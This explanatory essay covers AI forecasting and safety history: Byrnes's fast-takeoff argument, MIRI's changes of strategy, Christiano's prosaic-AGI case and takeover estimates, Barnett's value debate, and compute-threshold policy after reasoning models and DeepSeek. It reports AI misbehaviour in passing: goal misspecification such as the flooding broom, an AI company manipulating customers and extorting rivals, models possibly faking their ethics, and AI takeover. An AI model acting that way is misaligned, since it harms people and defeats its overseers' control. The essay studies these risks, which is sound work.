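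Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of roughly 100 million similar units. He believes that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome. The same design allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories, and none has led to a useful AI system.

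He then makes several guesses about what would follow the discovery:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a human-level system | About a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022 |
| Work needed to get from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time that this would take | 0 to 2 years |
| Groups able to train such a system | Tens of thousands |
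| Wait until the paradigm arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A thousandth of that, 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, is a fiftieth of Erdil's estimate of the computation a brain performs by age 30. Byrnes thinks a single gaming chip would be enough, although a team would probably use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI systems do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

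The interval would be short because of how the system would learn. Language models imitate human text, which gives them many useful abilities early but, in Byrnes's view, makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Once it reached human level this way, it could go further with more training and little new research. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person was hard, but making it superhuman took little extra work.

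On this account, change could be sudden even if AI didn't speed up its own development. The weaker versions that Christiano expects would exist too briefly and be too obscure for anyone to use them much. The inventors wouldn't need money from customers to buy chips, and their engineers would rather improve the system than prepare it for sale.

The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues for a slower transition. An early version of the new algorithm would be less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, but developers could run it on the enormous clusters they had already built for language models. They could also get useful results sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming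 chip. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a thousandfold gap would take about six years to close.

Byrnes doubts that such a rate would apply. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models went through a long series of improvements largely because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, and that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on them. He also expects the 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain to help researchers fill in what is missing once they understand the main idea. The commenter thinks it unlikely that researchers would work out the rest so quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to get from that core to today's systems.

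They also interpret the Go programs differently. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That would slow down a developer whose training runs already filled a data centre. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming chip is enough to reach human level, even the higher figure means only 300 chips, which many companies and universities could afford. The objection therefore depends on early versions needing much more compute than Byrnes estimates, and he doesn't defend his estimate in this essay. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but the first working version could still be inefficient.

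The events of 2026 have weakened another part of Byrnes's case. He expected language models to remain helpful research tools, comparable to a search engine. By Patel's account, they have since produced hundreds of research results in mathematics and solved a Millennium Prize problem. If language models can contribute that much in mathematics, they may also help to find the next paradigm, which could then arrive sooner and in a large laboratory. Byrnes replies that this wouldn't change what happens after the discovery, which is what worries him.

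### Which developers would gain

The amount of compute needed to benefit from a breakthrough matters as much as the size of the breakthrough. For example, a large laboratory might have 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a training run and a small one 10<sup>22</sup>. One method might multiply efficiency by 50 in the large run but only by 2 in the small one, while another multiplies it by 50 in both. The table shows how much compute each laboratory would have needed to get the same result with the old method.

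| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 |
| Method that pays mainly at scale | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 250,000 |
| Method that pays equally at any scale | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10,000 |

The scale-dependent method makes the large laboratory's lead 25 times bigger. The other method leaves the lead unchanged, but it lets the small laboratory build a model that would previously have taken 50 times the resources. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, it also lets many more groups build dangerous ones.

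Language models have mostly followed the first pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods developed over about a decade made the largest training runs thousands of times more efficient, but very small ones perhaps only 20 times more efficient. Chips improved about 32-fold in ten years, so a developer with a tiny budget gained more from better hardware than from better methods. Large laboratories are also more likely to recognize a scale-dependent method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A developer without a big cluster would have no reason to keep such a method.

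Such a method could take effect faster today than the transformer did. In 2017 nobody had clusters large enough to get the transformer's full benefit, and companies spent years building them. Those clusters now exist, so a laboratory could move from a promising medium-sized test to a very large run within months. The change would be sudden, but it would happen at a few companies that governments already know about.

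A method that needs little computing power would be harder to monitor. Byrnes expects it to come from researchers who test small models and publish their results, and he thinks rules on giant data centres would help only slightly. The largest laboratories would still have an advantage, because they could run far more copies of the resulting system. The only realistic way he sees to slow things down deliberately is for one group to keep the algorithm secret, get far ahead of everyone else, and use its lead for testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

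## How have past surprises changed safety research and estimates of risk?

Like Byrnes, who worries about an algorithm that nobody has found yet, many people who studied the dangers of AI before about 2015 didn't know how the first dangerous system would work. They reasoned about an idealized agent that pursues whatever goal its programmers give it. Deep learning then produced capable systems without anyone writing down a goal for them, and language models could discuss human values sensibly long before they could do original science. These surprises mostly led people to expect advanced AI sooner. Deep learning also shifted researchers' concern from goals that people specify badly to goals that training produces without anyone knowing what they are. Researchers still disagree about whether language models made that danger smaller.

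### An agent of unknown design

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of the older picture. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines the programmer of a "seed AI", an early system that will go on to improve itself. The programmer wants it to promote some human value, such as happiness. Bostrom treats the AI as an agent that maximizes expected utility. A utility function U gives every possible outcome o a score, and the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

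EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The programmer has to find a U that captures what people mean by happiness, and anything U leaves out has no effect on which action is chosen. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the problem with the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, with no term for flooding the room. If stopping leaves the cauldron full with a probability of 0.99, and pouring more water raises this to 0.999, the broom keeps pouring even as the room floods.

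Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) notes that Bostrom wrote three years before the transformer appeared. But his argument was meant to hold for any AI design, as was MIRI's research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) recalls that MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people intend.

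*MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) explains how MIRI chose what to work on when nobody knew what the AI would look like. The institute's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". One example gives a programmer a computer the size of Jupiter and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from a sealed, indestructible box, the programmer could succeed by brute force. The program would treat every possible piece of software as a guess about how the box works, discard the guesses that disagree with its observations, favour the simpler ones that remain, and take the actions they predict will score best. It could do all this without looking inside any of the guesses.

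This method fails for diamond because the world doesn't come with a score for how much diamond it contains. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep the same goal after it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program even with unlimited computing power, and Soares concluded that some basic theory was missing.

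The problems MIRI selected follow from this picture. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists realistic world models, decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts, and "Vingean reflection", which is how an agent can trust a successor that is smarter than itself. It also lists designs that tolerate their makers' errors, and the specification of values. MIRI wanted the agent to learn human values and didn't expect anyone to write them out by hand, but somebody still had to design the learning process and connect its result to the part of the program that chooses actions.

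Claude Shannon set a precedent for this approach in 1950, when he described how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. His ideas remained useful until Deep Blue beat the world champion nearly half a century later. But MIRI's problems depended more on an AI's design than Soares had hoped. They assume a program with a world model that its makers can inspect and a separate component that holds its goal, and a neural network has neither by default.

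### From written goals to trained ones

A developer who trains a neural network chooses the data and a way of scoring the output, lets a procedure called gradient descent adjust the parameters, and then tests the result. If the network ends up pursuing a goal, nobody put it there deliberately. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up wanting things that only went along with passing on genes in the past, and they have since invented contraception.

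MIRI's 2015 case already included part of this worry. Soares described a 2002 experiment in which two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution had none of the capacitors that a human designer would have used. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Although nobody had written a bad goal, the search had found a solution that passed the test but would have failed anywhere else. In 2017 MIRI took up a related problem, the danger that parts of a system develop aims that conflict with those of the whole. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) lists this among the institute's more significant changes of research direction.

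Deep learning also changed estimates of when AGI would arrive and what kind of system it would be. Within a few months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to beating the very best. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* attributes this to known techniques that met surprisingly few obstacles at a larger scale, "without any new conceptual breakthroughs". MIRI's senior staff therefore lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival people in other fields. They moderately raised their probability of AGI before 2035 and put more weight on scenarios in which AGI shares features with existing machine learning. Other reasons MIRI mentioned were growing investment, the number of leading laboratories that had made AGI their goal, and clearer signs that these laboratories' work could be profitable.

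The change in research had begun a year earlier, in 2016, when MIRI assigned half of its research team to a new agenda on advanced machine-learning systems. The agenda kept the old question of how to specify a satisfactory objective. Taylor et al. (2016) warned that simple attempts usually produce an objective that rewards behaviour nobody intended.

### Christiano's case for planning without new ideas

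In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that researchers might build "prosaic AGI", a system that matches human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought safety researchers should make this case their largest focus. He said the field might already know what powerful AI would look like, in reply to the common objections that safety work could not be useful, or could be put off, until it did.

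He put the chance of prosaic AGI only at more than 10 percent, so his argument didn't depend on its being likely. One reason was that he guessed an hour of alignment research was worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and AI that arrived early would probably use known methods. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI comes early and uses known methods, and a 90 percent chance that it comes later and needs new ones. The early case then has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 for the later one, so slightly more than half the value of today's research lies in the less likely case.

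Another reason was that not knowing the details of the eventual design was only a small handicap. Suppose each possible design would require a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely design has a 25 percent chance of being the right one. Knowing the right design in advance would then make the work at most four times as productive as working on the most likely one now. Christiano also expected that any other kind of AGI would use many of the same techniques, so part of the work would carry over.

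MIRI's researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano doubted that anyone could be confident of this, because it is a claim about every possible solution. If it was infeasible, he wanted strong evidence of that as early as possible, since people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

He acknowledged that his proposal's main weakness was that no approach to alignment was "shovel-ready". He could imagine code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and adjustment, but not code that would make such a system pursue what people want. Reinforcement learning maximized rewards that a computer could easily calculate, such as profit. An automated company trained to maximize profit might make better and cheaper products, but it might also manipulate its customers or extort its rivals, and its shareholders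 would benefit only as long as they controlled its hardware.

The next few years supported much of Christiano's case. At OpenAI he helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and those predictions become the reward. He and his colleagues first tried this on simple games and simulated robots. It later became a standard way to train language models to follow instructions, even though the architecture they use, the transformer, didn't exist when he wrote his proposal. In this case he was right that alignment research could do without knowing the model architecture. The method partly filled the gap he had described, but it teaches a system to produce what people approve of, which can include things that are bad for them or that they have misunderstood.

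### MIRI changes course three times

MIRI drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the success of deep learning. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that could replace gradient descent. MIRI wanted these foundations to be transparent, even if they were no more efficient, because it thought an AGI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its robustness. In effect, MIRI was trying to make a conceptual breakthrough before the rest of the field reached AGI by other means.

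MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Soares explained that it couldn't tell in advance whether its insights would only improve safety or would also help others build more capable AI. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, makes computing safer without making it faster, so anyone who discovers something like it can publish freely. Probability theory alone isn't enough to recognize a picture of a cat, but it was central to developing programs that can. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

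Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. By January 2024 MIRI expected to give policy and public communication priority over research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The institute gave a mixture of reasons each time:

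| Year | Reasons that concern AI technology | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rapid progress in machine learning; the opacity of its methods | More money; work that ordinary engineers could help with; fear of helping others build AGI; better concentration in private |
| 2020 | A sense that AGI might be too near for such slow work | Possible mistakes in carrying out the project, flaws in its theory, or the difficulty of the subject |
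| 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed better than some staff expected | Little progress on alignment anywhere; politicians and the public more willing to listen |

Technical surprises explain only part of this history. MIRI's 2020 announcement of failure wasn't a reaction to any particular system, and it didn't mention GPT-3, which had appeared seven months earlier. Soares said he didn't know whether the team's execution, the theory or the subject itself was to blame. Outsiders can't judge either, because MIRI kept most of the work private. The expected arrival date of advanced AI still mattered, because researchers who thought they had 40 years might have accepted the same rate of progress.

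In 2024 MIRI's technical reason was more specific: some of its staff now found it more plausible that someone could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with "relatively few (or no) additional algorithmic advances". Most of its researchers had given AGI forecasts in a poll in autumn 2023, and the median was nine years away. But Bourgon gave at least as much weight to politics. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI had long thought a treaty too hard to achieve, but it became more hopeful about one as it grew more pessimistic about a technical solution.

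One member of MIRI dissented from the new priorities in a footnote, arguing that research was still what the institute did best and that well-supported technical arguments would do more to persuade regulators and laboratories. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly discourage people from technical work.

### Does understanding human values make AI safer?

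Yudkowsky once illustrated the complexity of values with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother far away from a burning building and throws her out of it. A language model such as GPT-4 would interpret a request to rescue the mother as a request to get her out unharmed. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they once did.

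Matthew Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of what people value, and that it always saw a further difficulty in getting an AI to care. He focuses on a task between the two, which is building a function that people could consult and that would score any outcome about as well as an ordinary person could. An AI that merely understood values wouldn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing one, because it answers moral questions reasonably when asked. He cites a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". He also cites the talk about the cauldron, in which Soares called Mickey's broom "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

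Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers people would approve of. In his account, the complexity of values matters because a simple goal might get into an AI's preferences by luck, while training will almost certainly fail to instill a complicated one. Even if a model can describe human values, training may not have given it those values.

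As one commenter summarized Barnett's argument, if GPT-4 already contains roughly the right values, the target is no longer complicated, because a programmer can write a short instruction that tells the AI to ask GPT-4 what is good. A reply on MIRI's side pointed out that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model built into the system could follow the system's whole train of thought.

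The telephone comparison is right about motives, since good advice doesn't make anyone follow it. The objection is also right that an adviser inside the system is far more useful than a stranger. It is still unknown whether the adviser's judgement would be reliable in extraordinary cases. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, which works well in ordinary cases. But a powerful system searching for the highest-scoring outcome will consider extraordinary ones, including any that the adviser wrongly rates as excellent. MIRI had discussed this problem for years under the name "edge instantiation", and good answers to everyday moral questions are little evidence that it has been solved.

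Some participants proposed tests that could make the disagreement more concrete. Vojta Kovarik agreed that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but said the difficulty had always been making powerful AI care about them robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, even without extra input or output filters. Another commenter suggested making systems "think out loud" in text that people can read. Developers did something close to this a year later with reasoning models, to improve performance, so in this respect language ability helped safety more than MIRI's side of the discussion expected.

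Barnett quotes a concession that Yudkowsky and a colleague hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at science. They were wrong about the order in which abilities would appear, and the actual order left time to use language models in safety research. A reply from MIRI's side called the rise of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because neural networks are so opaque, and language models only a small update in favour. Barnett was more optimistic. He wrote in *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform* that GPT-4 might be faking its apparent ethics, but that alignment more plausibly just generalizes well, like many other properties of trained models. He added that this doesn't immediately show that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align.

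The argument continued in November 2026, when Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed on Patel's podcast about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly "seem to be pretty nice". Barnett has the better case on the narrow point. An AI that floods a room because nobody mentioned the floor now looks much less likely than it did in 2014, so the risk from misunderstood instructions is lower. This is weaker evidence about the risk from a system that understands its instructions perfectly but has learned to pursue a different goal, which was already MIRI's main concern by 2018.

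### Hinton's revision in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create deep learning, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did.

Hinton explained his change of mind by comparing large language models with the brain. A model had about a trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion, yet the model held far more knowledge than any one person, so he inferred that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. He was also struck that many copies of a model can learn different things and then share them all at once, while people can share what they learn only slowly, by talking. He now thought that digital minds might have a lasting advantage over biological ones, which changed his view of the nature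 of the threat as well as its timing.

The inference about learning is disputable, because a model's broad knowledge may come from the huge amount of text it is trained on rather than from a better algorithm. The point about sharing doesn't depend on this, because any AI that runs as identical copies can share knowledge between them.

Hinton's estimates of the risk from AI have varied. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. It also quotes him from April 2024 as putting the existential risk above 50 percent. Only the lower estimate has a time limit, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but they are too far apart to treat either as precise.

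### Christiano's estimate in November 2026

Christiano now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he estimated about a one-in-three chance that AI developers would build superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes that superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers proceeded at full speed.

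Christiano puts the chance of building superintelligence at about 33 percent if developers move at full speed, and the total risk of a takeover within the year above 10 percent. If such a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that people would lose control in more than about 30 percent of the cases in which someone built it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

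Christiano had given a figure of 10 percent in an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. That figure had no one-year limit, and it covered only failures of alignment, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to. He noted then that it was lower than the estimates of many people who cared about the risk. We can't tell from the two figures how much his estimate has risen, although a similar number for a single year is clearly far more alarming.

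He gave several reasons in 2026, starting with the growing automation of AI research. He thought security at the leading laboratories was too weak to prevent the theft of a powerful model or the methods behind it, so a developer that delayed release for safety reasons might not gain much time. He also doubted that the laboratories' risk assessments would detect trouble early enough.

The surprise of 2026 mainly changed Christiano's timeline and did not require a new theory of the danger. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. Christiano's worries about theft and poor oversight are more concrete than they could have been then, because particular companies now have the systems in question.

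Christiano's interview quickly affected other people's estimates. Häggström was already coming to believe that enormous changes could happen within months, and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's words added "further fuel". A revision prompted partly by the interview adds little independent evidence beyond Christiano's own view.

Expecting advanced AI sooner can change research plans even if the danger stays the same. MIRI abandoned its search for new foundations partly because it seemed too slow, and almost any fundamental research would be too slow if advanced AI were a year away. Christiano expects that better tests and fixes for known failures will keep working for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out the rest during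 the intelligence explosion.

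## What did reasoning models and DeepSeek do to policies built on compute?

Governments also have to plan for AI that nobody has built yet, and laws and national programmes are harder to change than research agendas. Since 2022, governments have based much of this planning on compute, through export controls on chips and compute thresholds in safety rules. Reasoning models then weakened the link between training compute and ability, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to the leading American models for less money. Both developments made training compute a worse guide to which models might be dangerous, but they did much less to reduce the advantage of owning a lot of chips.

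### Japan's Fifth Generation project

An earlier government plan had also depended on one approach to AI. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to overtake the American computer industry. Its planners assumed that intelligent machines would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Such searches were slow on ordinary computers, so the project set out to build machines with many processors working at once. The target was between 100 million and a billion logical steps a second, compared with about 100,000 on a typical workstation at the time.

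Ordinary chips improved faster than the planners expected, and general-purpose workstations soon outran the specialised machines. Logic programming was hard to combine with parallel hardware, because the languages that ran well on many processors gave up much of what had made logic attractive. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times story from June 1992, when the project had cost $400 million and the government was offering the project's software free to anyone. The newspaper judged that the plan had seemed wise in 1982 but the industry had since moved in another direction, so Japan's ability to stick to a long-term goal had become a liability. The project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

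By then Japan's plan had changed policy elsewhere. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and *Project START* describes it, along with Europe's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey, as a response to the Japanese challenge. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its own programme with *Strategic Computing* (1983), which proposed spending about $600 million over five years on a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help run a naval battle. Japan had bet on hand-written rules, and DARPA's programme partly did the same by relying heavily on expert systems.

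Roland's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes how DARPA's director connected it to worries in Congress about Japanese competition, although the plan's executive summary doesn't mention Japan. Many of the programme's veterans preferred to credit the technical opportunity that better chips had created. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and did not get machine intelligence. Its managers dropped the weak parts and continued the strong ones under the name "high performance computing". They could do this because fast parallel computers were useful whichever approach to AI turned out to work.

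### A number that stands in for ability

Compute policies assume something about how AI improves, even though they don't commit a government to one programming method. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that for years models became more capable fairly predictably as developers used more compute and data. Regulators expected worrying abilities to appear first in the most capable models, so they could use training compute to pick out a handful of models and leave the rest of the industry alone. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

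Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer faces additional requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP together with a test of the company's revenue. An order by President Biden had also used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as its threshold for requiring companies to report to the federal government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, which happened to be the day DeepSeek released R1.

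Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has an ability that worries regulators, and better methods then make training 30 times as efficient. Another developer can now produce the same ability with

10<sup>26</sup> / 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, so the new model falls below both although it is as dangerous as the old one. The change would take about three years at the threefold yearly improvement that researchers have measured for pretraining, or a year and a half at Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training. It would take longer if the gain depended on scale, as the transformer's did, because the smaller run would benefit less.

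Regulators could lower the thresholds to match, but the rules would then cover many more developers, along with less efficient models of the same size that lack the ability. A fixed threshold can also cover a growing number of unremarkable models while missing an efficient and dangerous one. Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to pretrain leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a training run that matches the largest in the world is only a twenty-fifth the size of the largest two years later.

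Something close to the example has already happened. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If that figure covers every stage of training, some of the most capable models in the world don't meet California's definition of a frontier model.

### Later training and longer answers

Reasoning models changed the relationship between compute and ability more abruptly than steady efficiency gains would have. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025, when such models were new. By October its writers had decided that one report a year was too slow. In their first "key update" to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) attribute many of the past year's biggest gains to techniques that developers apply after pretraining and to the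 extra compute that models use to answer.

At the start of 2024, the best systems could solve almost none of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks. They solved about 40 percent late that year and over 60 percent by the time of the update. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, scores rose from under 5 percent for models of early 2024 to about 26 percent in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues warn that such scores may overstate some of the progress. On SWE-bench Verified, models sometimes reproduced up to 35 percent of a problem's text word for word, a sign that they had memorized it in training. Developers were also still making training runs larger. The four largest so far all belonged to models published in 2025.

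The update's writers said in *Transformer* that reasoning models had become "background infrastructure" in less than a year. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* presents the new publishing schedule as a way to get evidence to policymakers in time. The update itself recommends no policy.

Both laws count reinforcement learning as training. SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total, and the European threshold covers compute that a developer uses to generate training data. But at first, reinforcement learning used too little compute to add much to the total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that in early 2025 a developer could get very large gains by spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000. That money buys a tiny fraction of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Reinforcement learning added more to the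 total as companies enlarged this stage. Ord mentions reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4 in 2025.

Neither threshold counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that uses 10,000 times more compute per answer and performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. He also cites a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute per answer helps about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. By that rule, the extra compute in his example should help as much as 81 (3<sup>4</sup>) to 10,000 (10<sup>4</sup>) times as much pretraining compute, a range that includes his thousandfold gain. At the low end, the model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is still eight times the European threshold.

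Using more compute per answer has two limits. Performance often stops improving after compute has grown by a few factors of ten, although developers keep finding ways to extend the gains, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Answers also become very expensive. A company with millions of customers couldn't afford to multiply its costs by 10,000, but someone who wanted help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a few good answers.

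### Ord's two futures

Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on where developers put the extra compute. If most of it goes into answering users, each new model comes into use more gradually, because a company that needs 100 times as much compute for each copy can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give governments time to study them. Stolen or freely published models would matter somewhat less, because whoever obtained one would still have to pay to run it.

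Governments would find AI harder to monitor in such a world. Pretraining works best in one very large data centre, which is easy to notice, but a company can spread inference over many sites. Ord therefore expects data-centre monitoring, chip export controls and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers to become less effective.

Developers might instead use the extra compute inside training. They would let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It started with random moves, searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network proposed, and then trained the network to match the results of the search. After 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours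 it beat that version by 100 games to none. After 40 days its final network could play at a professional level without any search.

Ord wasn't sure this would work for language models, and in October 2025 he took the lack of any successful example as a reason for doubt. If it did work, a company could make its best models much more capable before anyone outside it knew. The compute would count under the AI Act, but the Act's duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the European market.

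Events in 2026 fit parts of both futures. The first assumed that pretrained models would stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly, but pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ord's worry about hidden progress looks better founded. The loss record Anthropic published in December 2026 included an unreleased model from November that outsiders could not try. It scored about ten points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index than OpenAI's best public model.

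Regulators have adjusted their rules but kept compute thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires them to account for the compute a model uses when it answers. The AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if it falls below the threshold. SB 53 contains no such power, but it requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* still describes AI governance as centred on training. Ord doesn't want to abandon compute thresholds. He expects that the most capable models will still tend to be the ones with a lot of compute behind them, because models with large training runs also benefit from longer answers.

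### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary pretrained model, in December 2024 and followed it a few weeks later with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. NBC 5 reported that the company's app reached the top of Apple's App Store and unsettled American markets. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17 percent. Investors seem to have thought that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good AI needed fewer of them.

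V3 is a real case of the worked example. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on any given token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The model that moved world markets was therefore well below both thresholds, and the reasoning stage that turned it into R1 probably added little.

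Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's cost was roughly on trend. He guessed that costs were falling fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much as Sonnet had. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than Sonnet, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Amodei had a stake in the question because his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

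DeepSeek reported that V3 cost about $6 million to train. With an expected saving of eightfold, a model on trend at that price implies that Sonnet cost about $48 million. If costs fall threefold a year, the expected saving is about sixfold and the implied cost is $36 million. V3 was on trend if Sonnet's cost was near either figure, but Amodei said only that it was "a few $10M's", and nobody outside Anthropic can check. The $6 million also covers only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, though Amodei could not confirm this.

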